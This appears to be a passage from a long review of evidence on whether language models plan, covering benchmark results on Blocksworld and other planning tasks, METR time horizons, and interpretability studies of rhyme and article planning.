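In one set of 33 problems, the towers grew taller and more numerous as the number of goal blocks increased. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of them, always with the shortest possible plan, the longest of which had 536 actions. LAMA solved seven. The researchers also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or tables. Gemini solved 14 of these, again with the shortest possible plans, including one of 1,284 actions. But it failed on some easy graph problems, so it was less dependable in this form.

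Bohnet and colleagues gave LAMA, a classical planner, only 60 seconds per problem, so the "hard wall" they describe for classical search reflects what it can solve in a minute. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

The results were weaker in two other sets. When the problems had up to 207 towers with one goal block in each, Gemini found valid plans for 14 of 43, and nine of these were the shortest possible. One of the others used 456 actions where 268 would have been enough. The second set put two goal blocks in each tower. The quickest solution then moves some goal blocks straight from their old tower onto the new one, without a stop on the table. Gemini solved 18 of 50 problems but found the shortest plan for only five. (The main text of the paper puts the success rate at about 58 per cent for both sets, which doesn't agree with its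 detailed results.)

Bohnet and colleagues infer that Gemini had learned an efficient method for the simpler arrangement and used a less efficient one when the goal blocks obstructed each other. That is plausible, but the longer plans may also reflect the prompt, which asked for a correct plan but not a short one. Even these longer plans were often shorter than LAMA's. With 12 towers, the shortest plan had 152 actions, Gemini's had 182 and LAMA's had 260.

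### Scores that disagree

Other recent tests give a less orderly picture. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tried newer models on four sets of PlanBench problems, with three runs of 50 problems on each. These are the percentages that the models solved without help:

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 99.2 |
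| Logistics | 49.3 | 96.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 97.0 |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3 | 97.5 |

Gemini-3-flash scores close to the maximum on these tests, including the disguised ones that every model before o1 failed. GPT-5.4's average of about 28 per cent is harder to believe, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 76.6 per cent. OpenAI lets users choose how much its models reason, so GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning. In any case, its scores are weak evidence of the most it can do.

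The grading adds more uncertainty. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan instead of running the plan through a checker. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for a PlanBench set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between the two models in the table, but it would easily hide the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu.

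When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problem into PDDL and a conventional program found the plan, it scored 90 per cent on Depots and 100 per cent on the other three sets. The model evidently understood the rules well enough to write them down formally, but had trouble working out what to do.

Models find it harder to plan from pictures than from text. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five kinds of visual puzzle, in which they chose one move at a time and saw a new image after each. They had to rotate pipes until all of them connected, draw a single line that separated coloured squares, swap blocks into order, trap a moving cat and untangle ropes. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best planning programs on text, solved 4.2 per cent. Part of the gap may come from misreading images,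 since a model that does so will choose bad moves however well it plans. But every model did better at answering questions about such scenes than at acting on them. The cat puzzle is the closest to giving advice, because the player has to guess where the cat will go next. GPT-6 Astra trapped the cat about half the time.

One weakness that matters especially for an adviser is that models often fail to recognise when a goal is out of reach. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 problems written in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution. Across 1,800 attempts with four models, the systems recognised an impossible problem less than 10 per cent of the time. An early version of o1 had recognised 27 per cent of impossible Blocksworld problems. If there are no affordable premises within reach of the bakery's customers,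 its owner needs to know, but a system with this weakness would give her a plan anyway.

The other weakness is acting without checking the situation first. In half of the experiment, the model had to carry out its plan step by step, could inspect the situation at any time, and failed immediately if it tried something impossible. The best setup solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems when it only had to write out a plan, but at most 40 per cent when it had to act. This drop was avoidable, because a model can always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Instead, the models changed things far more often than they checked them. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so stronger models may well do better on both weaknesses.

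### Tasks that take people hours or days

Practical work rarely specifies every rule in advance, as formal puzzles do. The research organisation METR measures AI progress on practical tasks by "time horizon", the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

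The forum post *tdko's shortform* gives METR's time horizon for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes. This falls to 25 minutes if the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks since it tested GPT-5.

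Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was. It affects the growth since GPT-5 less, because that growth started well above 30 minutes.

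A long task doesn't necessarily require a long plan, because a programmer or an AI agent can try something, read the error message and try again. Someone who works this way for a week may never look more than a few steps ahead. The bakery owner can't take back her signature on the hotel contract after seeing what happens, so success at software is only loosely related to success at advising her.

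Her question also has no known correct answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check the results. It may take two years to find out whether business advice was good, and even then the owner won't know how the alternative would have gone.

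Mathematical proofs are easy to check and can be extremely long. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models can't have recalled the proof. They must have assembled a long argument in which each part supports the next. Kambhampati had denied that language models could do this with plans. But readers can learn little from a finished proof or plan about how its author found it.

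### Rules and search

Premise 5 of the argument was that language models reliably give good answers when no stored answer fits. On formal planning problems, the best models now come much closer to this than GPT-4 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for about two-thirds of a set of hard new tasks, whether or not the tasks used meaningful names. But the best models are still not reliable on the largest tasks.

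The results are less conclusive on premise 4, that only planning could produce such answers, because a model may have learned a rule that works for every problem of a certain type. In the standard version of Spanner, for example, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. A worker who walks past the spanners can't go back for them, but the failure only becomes apparent at the gate. The rule "pick up every spanner you see" solves every task, however large, without looking ahead. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do particularly well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Blocksworld, too, Gemini's traces often follow the unstack-and-rebuild procedure.

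The scores don't show whether the model invents the rule while reading an unfamiliar task or learned it in training. Inventing the rule surely takes some planning, because the model has to foresee what happens at the gate to know that the spanners matter. A model that learned the rule in training may only be applying a habit.

The Miconic results suggest that some of the models' failures have little to do with search. Taking the passengers to their floors one at a time always works, and Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine. The tasks have up to 470 passengers, so it probably lost its place in some very long plans. Sokoban is a better test of search, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out and there is no simple rule for which pushes are safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the Sokoban tasks, and 14 when the names were random, which is hard to explain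 unless it worked out the consequences of at least some pushes. The planning programs, which certainly search, solved between 17 and 22.

A model that searched in writing would leave a recognisable record, because a search program keeps track of the situations it has yet to explore, those it has already visited and those that lead nowhere. Models do not have to keep such records by default, but one group of tests in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* made them do so in separate files, along with a list of candidate answers.

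Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro solved a Blocksworld problem, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. A model that explored many alternatives would probably use more tokens per step on larger problems, because it would reach more dead ends. A constant rate fits a model that traces which blocks lie on top of which, then clears them in order. The reasoning summaries Google provides describe the same procedure, in which the model finds block 3, lists the seven blocks above it, and moves each one to the table.

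Bohnet and colleagues call this simulation, meaning that the model keeps track of how each action changes the situation, rather than following a script such as "unstack everything". They favour this explanation because the model has to notice when a buried block becomes free, but they concede that it may only be repeating a pattern. Planning requires keeping track of consequences, but also using them to choose between courses of action.

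The traces also show little searching for the relevant blocks. The problem lists its facts in scrambled order, so the blocks of one tower are spread among hundreds of unrelated lines, yet Gemini's summaries go almost directly to the right ones. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that its hidden activations may represent the towers as something like a map, with neighbouring blocks close together, so that it can find a block without going through the whole list. They had only the model's text and token counts, and testing the idea would require access to the activations.

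## Rhymes and articles as evidence of hidden planning

Researchers who can examine a model's activations have mostly studied much smaller tasks than a tower of fifty blocks. Their favourite is the rhyming couplet. Its second line has to make sense and end on a certain sound, so an experimenter knows in advance roughly which word to look for and where it will come.

A model could write that second line by choosing each word to fit the words before it and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing the rhyme early and writing a line that leads up to it. Both methods might produce the same line.

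### The carrot and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model was improvising.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the first network's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound, and researchers label it by looking at the passages that activate it most. They can then trace which features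 increased the activity of which others as the model produced a given word.

The choice of "rabbit" traced back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active at the word "it" activated features for that rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

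A trail like this is only a hypothesis, since the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the candidates at the line break, or adding features for other words there, strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. In one test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from a different poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

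The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line, where they helped produce the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model no longer set up a comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This is the most important result in the study, because if the model were improvising and chose the rhyme only at the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" should not change the words before it.

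To test how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but does lead up to its last word. In other lines the added word looks tacked on, as when a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". The 70 per cent figure counts how often the line ended with the added word, so it is a better measure of the features' effect on the ending than on the rest of the line.

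The study acknowledges that it found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. The study's methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts tried, and the published examples were chosen from the successes. The couplet therefore shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

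A newer method suggests similar planning in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. Applied to Opus 4.6 as it completed the same couplet, the method produced a description of a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention text that was never in the prompt. There is also some causal evidence. According to besthub.dev's *How Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned it back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. The model then wrote "ferocious mouse".

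### "An" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as requiring both of the effects seen in the couplet. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for its appearance.

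A model may plan a word in advance without that plan affecting the words that lead up to it. For example, when a sentence begins "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But "Austin" probably has no part in producing the word in between, "is", which would come next whatever the capital was called.

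English articles offer a simple test of hidden planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave models one completed example, then a description to finish, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" has to depend on a word the model hasn't written yet.

The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the values set in training. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is a good strategy for a model that can't look ahead, because "a" is right for 77 per cent of the descriptions. The mid-sized models sometimes wrote "an" when it was needed, and the largest did so in more than 80 per cent of those cases.

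In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. They activated features that promote words beginning with "acc" and others that promote "an". When a model had correctly chosen "an", Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When it had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default and the planning features matter only for switching to "an".

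Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly, as a quirk of how the model stores words, by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the influence must pass through intermediate features, such as those for "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case there would be nothing to plan. This is harder to rule out with articles, so they also used sums. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number, and "is 1" is not plausibly a single word.

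The sums also show that a model can work out a later word without preparing for it. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could do the subtraction but mostly failed to write "is" before the answer 1, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose the right verb.

This ability did not carry over reliably to other languages. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" has to match the gender of the coming noun, no model wrote "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to intervene on. Chinese uses different measure words for different nouns, much as English has "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten Chinese sentences changed the measure word as expected up to about half the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, beginning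 with tasks common in their training data, and have no general planning mechanism.

### Qwen-3 looks up the rhyme late

The same models showed much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Its method, when traced, was closer to improvisation. There was little sign that the model had selected a rhyme when it started the second line. Towards the end of the line, features that mark the approaching end became active and made the model attend to the last word of the first line. It copied the rhyming sound from that word and then wrote a word with the same sound.

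The researchers could trigger this process early by amplifying, near the start of the second line, the features for an approaching line end. Models above the smallest size then rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. That rate is better than it seems, because even the best of them rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

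The test for backward planning was more demanding. If a model chooses earlier words to set up its rhyme, a line written for the new rhyme should make that rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new sound. It reached the new rhyme equally often from either line. When they stopped steering and gave it the new line, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, in the larger models by more than random variation would, but the new words didn't prepare for the new rhyme noticeably better than the original ones.

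In a few more promising couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so the model seemed to plan a short phrase. The researchers amplified such features while models continued simple children's stories. With the best model, only about 10 per cent of the continuations contained the intended word, had wording that prepared for that word, and made sense.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might appear late in a model's development. If a model doesn't anticipate "accountant" during the first stage of training and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake affects only one token. A model trained by trial and error on its own output must continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more. Reasoning models get much of this training, but these experiments ran Qwen-3 with its written reasoning switched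 off.

### Planning in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 much smaller open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reported planning in all of them.

Their method doesn't use transcoders. They collected first lines that ended in ten different rhyming sounds, with 85 lines per sound, and averaged the activations at the end of the lines for each sound. The difference between two averages gives a direction, for example from "-ing" to "-ight". They added this direction at a single token and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one Gemma model would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the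 unsteered model rhymed correctly.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning with a method they call regeneration. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word, and gave it to the model without the first line, so the model had no reason to rhyme. If the model still tended to choose a word with the original sound, the rest of the line must have been leading it to that sound. This happened more often than chance in every model. Lines written under steering led to their new sound about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

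They found the same pattern with articles. Each question had two possible answers that needed different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering towards "whale" at the end of a question about elephants made "an" rarer and "a" more common, and all 23 models shifted in the expected direction. A small experiment with sums gave a clearer result. When asked how many keys were left after 4 out of 7 had been lost, Gemma-3-27B correctly answered "are 3". When steered towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of responses and gave the answer as 1 in 58 per cent. The model never answered 1 when the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead, so steering must have changed the number it was about to give, and not only the verb. This was one of the most responsive prompts, though, and steering changed 3 to 1 only about 9 per cent of the time overall.

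### The line break and the rhyme word

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its candidate rhyme words at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which open models do the same, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a single activation. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the next token, so information about the rhyme was concentrated at the line break. In Gemma-3 this advantage grew steadily with size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Probes that looked equally far ahead in ordinary text did little better than guessing common words.

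The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. For example, they copied an activation from a prompt whose first line ended with "fear" into a prompt whose first line ended with "fright", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

Patching the rhyme word worked in nearly all the models, but patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the best layer produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time. In this model, patching the rhyme word stopped working at around the thirtieth of its 62 layers, just as patching the line break started to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and they traced it to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Patching only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced 90 per cent of the full effect.

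The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. A larger check with steering showed the same pattern, with rates of 85 to 95 per cent at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, both methods had almost no effect at the line break, although the probes could detect the rhyme, so these models don't appear to use the information the probes found.

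### Why the studies disagree

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the carrot line on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the study found no planning. The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. In a program that had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma because it was going to write the number 1 eight tokens later. Without the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

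The other study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like Haiku's. In one test, adding a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost nothing to 46 per cent, but only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. In a later correction, Jacopin explained that the line break has no causal effect in these models. An effect at the last token shows how the model chooses the next word, which doesn't require it to look ahead.

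The studies of couplets differ in the models they used, in where they intervened and in what they counted as success.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What they looked for | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the line break | A new last word, and a line that leads to it | Planned words in about half of the poems |
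| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for rhyming sounds, at the end of the first line | A new rhyme, and a line that suits it better than the old line did | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Average difference between sounds, at the rhyme word or line break | A new rhyme, and a line that leads to it more often than chance | Both in all models, weaker in small ones |
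| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Whole activations, at the rhyme word and line break separately | A new rhyme | Line break used only by Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a particular later word, at any earlier token | A different next word, a change further on, and loss of the later word | No planning |

The two studies agree more on their measurements than on their conclusions. Maar and colleagues also steered models at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui found the same effect in Gemma-3-27B but did not test Gemma-2-9B. Both studies found that Qwen and Llama models respond to changes at the rhyme word but hardly at all to changes at the line break. Maar and colleagues count this as planning, while Ma and Rui describe the models as relying on the rhyme word throughout.

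Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies define planning. Maar and colleagues require only that the model represent some property of the later word, such as its sound. Hanna and Ameisen require it to represent a specific word or concept, and Nainani and colleagues look for features that represent one particular word. This matters because the smaller models seem to represent sounds much better than words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suspect that only larger models develop planning for particular words.

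The two tests for backward planning also set different standards. A line passes the regeneration test if it leads to its rhyme slightly more often than chance, but it passes Hanna and Ameisen's test only if it leads to the rhyme more often than a line written for another rhyme, while the model is still being pushed towards the new sound. A strong push could produce the rhyme after almost any line and hide a small effect of the wording. Qwen-3 could therefore do a little backward planning, pass the regeneration test and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

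### A plan or a different word to rhyme with

Much of the evidence for planning in small models comes from steering at the last word of the first line. If an experimenter instead edits the text, changing that word from "fright" to "fear", the second line will end in something like "appear" whether the model plans or improvises. Steering or patching at the rhyme word in an early layer is almost the same as making this edit. Ma and Rui patched "fright" with "fear" in one of the first layers, and the model completed the line with "someone would appear". This shows that the model uses the rhyme word, which any model that can rhyme must do.

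Maar and colleagues checked that their steering wasn't just swapping one token for another. Most of their rhyming words are single tokens with no token in common, so the direction from "-ing" to "-ight" must represent the sound. But this doesn't rule out improvisation, because a model that improvises will also choose a word ending in "-ight" when it reaches the end of the second line if the first line now seems to end in "-ight".

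The experiment with questions has a similar weakness. Steering may be changing what the model takes the question to be about, from an animal with a trunk to one that lives in the sea, even though it can't simply be replacing the word "whale", which isn't in the question. The change from "an" to "a" is still good evidence of backward planning, because the article comes before the noun, but it doesn't establish that the model had stored its answer at the end of the question.

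For couplets, the better evidence comes from the middle of the line. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", whereas "where true joy will" does not. Regeneration measures whether a line leads to its rhyme, and a change to the rhyme word alone wouldn't explain why lines do so more often than chance. But related meanings might. Many words in "-ight", such as "night", "light" and "bright", are related, so a direction built from lines that end in them could also push the poem towards the subject of light. A poem about light will often end in "light" without any planning. This can't explain the results for every sound, since words in "-ip" or "-oat" have less in common, but it could inflate the scores.

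A model may also start preparing for a rhyme late. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the rhyme word and the line break from every token of the second line. These heads strongly influenced the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. In four couplets, copying the two heads' steered output into an unsteered run reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of steering. This looks like a more capable version of what Qwen-3 does, with the model attending to the first line again as it nears the rhyme.

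A model that works this way can still be planning, because planning doesn't require it to store a decision at the line break. If it chooses "golden" because "golden light" will rhyme, it is choosing a word for what that word leads to, even if it looked up the sound only a moment earlier. But if it looks up the sound only when it is about to write the rhyme, it isn't planning. Steering at the rhyme word produces the same final rhyme in both cases.

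Effects at the line break are more informative because a line break has no sound of its own. However, Gemma-3-27B may store little more there than a copy of the rhyme word's sound, which the five attention heads carry. The model also does not depend on that copy. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from using information from the line break, Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well by using the rhyme word. When they blocked the rhyme word instead, it still rhymed well by using the line break. It failed only when they blocked both.

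Haiku's couplet remains the strongest case. Neither "rabbit" nor "habit" is in the first line, so the model can't have copied them, and suppressing one of them changed the words leading up to the end of the couplet. No open model in these studies has shown both effects as clearly in a couplet. That may be because the open models are smaller, though Llama-3.1-70B, which Ma and Rui tested, is not small and showed no sign of using the line break.

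### A few words ahead

The distances in these examples are short. "Accountant" comes one word after "an", and the number of dogs comes one word after "is". In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

The models' plans are also very limited in scope. In a couplet, a plan succeeds if the line ends on the right word, and the model writes that word itself. It never has to predict anything outside its own text, such as how a higher rent would affect a bakery.

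Haiku's two candidates are the closest these experiments come to showing a model weighing options. But both were active because they fitted the rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues did not find that the model worked out what line each would produce and chose the better one. An adviser that plans would have to do something similar with moving and signing the contract, looking two years ahead instead of eight tokens.

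## How far ahead hidden states reach in ordinary answers

A model writing a couplet has to end on a certain sound, so planning ahead is useful. Advice to the bakery owner is ordinary prose with no such requirement. The finished answer could read the same whether the model settled on "move" before its first word and spent three paragraphs leading up to it, or reached that recommendation only after discussing the lease and then the hotel.

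### Predicting an answer before its first word

When a model has read a prompt but not yet written anything, its activations already contain a good deal of information about the coming answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded these activations, let the model answer, and trained small probes to predict six properties of the answer from the activations alone:

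- how many tokens long it would be
- how many steps it would take to solve a maths problem
- which of four animals it would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer to a hard medical or science question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly

The researchers tried to choose tasks in which the first word of the answer would not reveal the property the probe was meant to predict. For example, if a model has to say yes or no in either French or English, a probe can predict "oui" or "non" over "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language. So in the multiple-choice task, the model had to give an explanation before naming an option.

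The main tests used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the versions of those models from before chat training. The probes beat random guessing on all six properties. For the chat version of Qwen2-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for the number of steps, where 1 means the probe ranked every answer correctly. When the researchers trained a probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of an answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

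Much of this information could come from the question, though. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date. Whether a model gets a medical question right depends largely on how hard the question is, and presumably no model plans its wrong answers. Predictions from hidden states that beat random guessing are therefore only weak evidence of planning.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the length of a reasoning trace. The predictions were good for a digit-counting task, because a longer list takes longer to count. They were unreliable for a task in which the model had to follow links from point to point, where the length of the trace depended on a route the model had not yet followed.

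The models were also poor at estimating the length of their own answers when asked. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's activations contain more of its plan than the model can report. But the same gap would appear without a plan, because a probe trained on thousands of answers can learn that essay requests lead to long answers even if the model never represented a length.

The animal and the multiple-choice option are better evidence, since the question doesn't determine them so directly. But both involve looking only a short distance ahead. In the prompts Dong and colleagues list, the chat models had to introduce the animal in a single sentence and explain their choice of option "in one short sentence", whereas an answer to the bakery owner might run to twenty sentences.

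Prediction was also less accurate in the middle of an answer than at either end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on the next few words, and returns to the plan near the end. But they trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so accuracy could also have dipped because the model represents the same information differently once it is writing.

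### Information that a model doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen object that predicting a model's output doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily learn to predict that 20 will come seven places after the 6, but the model only has to add two each time. Their definition of latent planning requires a representation to influence what the model writes, which a probe can't establish.

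They tested this on the story animals by giving several models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asking for one more sentence that introduced an animal, and keeping the cases with the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing, which is consistent with the original finding. The results for the newer Qwen-3 models were mixed, with scores near 0.6 for two of them and below 0.5 for the rest.

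Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt, in every layer, with those from the second. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. Every model they patched did so less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases kept the original animal. The wording before the animal didn't point to a particular one either. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

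The experiment shows that the model hardly depended on the activations in which the probe had found the animal. Dong and colleagues hadn't tested whether it did, and left the question for later research. The experiment doesn't rule out an early decision about the animal, because the model could still use the rest of the first prompt, which the researchers had left unchanged. If something earlier in the story made a fox likely, that influence would have survived the swap.

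### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui checked whether probes can predict later words in any text, because if they can, predicting a rhyme at the line break would be little evidence of planning. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and trained probes to predict the token one place ahead, two places ahead and so on. For comparison, they used a rule that ignores the activations and guesses the most common tokens.

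The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than the rule in any layer of the three models. In couplets, the probes had done far better at about the same distance.

Xu and colleagues found a similar decline in reasoning traces. They gave their probe five guesses at each later token, and one of the five was right more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell after that, except in tasks where the trace follows a fixed format, such as counting through a list.

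These results make it unlikely that a model's hidden states contain a word-for-word draft of its answer, but they could still contain its conclusion. For example, they might encode a recommendation to move without encoding whether the eighth word will be "shop" or "premises". Ma and Rui also trained their probes on only 1,000 passages, in which most words are rare, so the probes may have missed some of the information in the hidden states.

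### When a task needs a longer view

Another weakness of probes is that a flexible one may combine separate pieces of information into a prediction that the model never made. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, by Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by measuring how closely two sets of activations are related, without training anything to predict one from the other.

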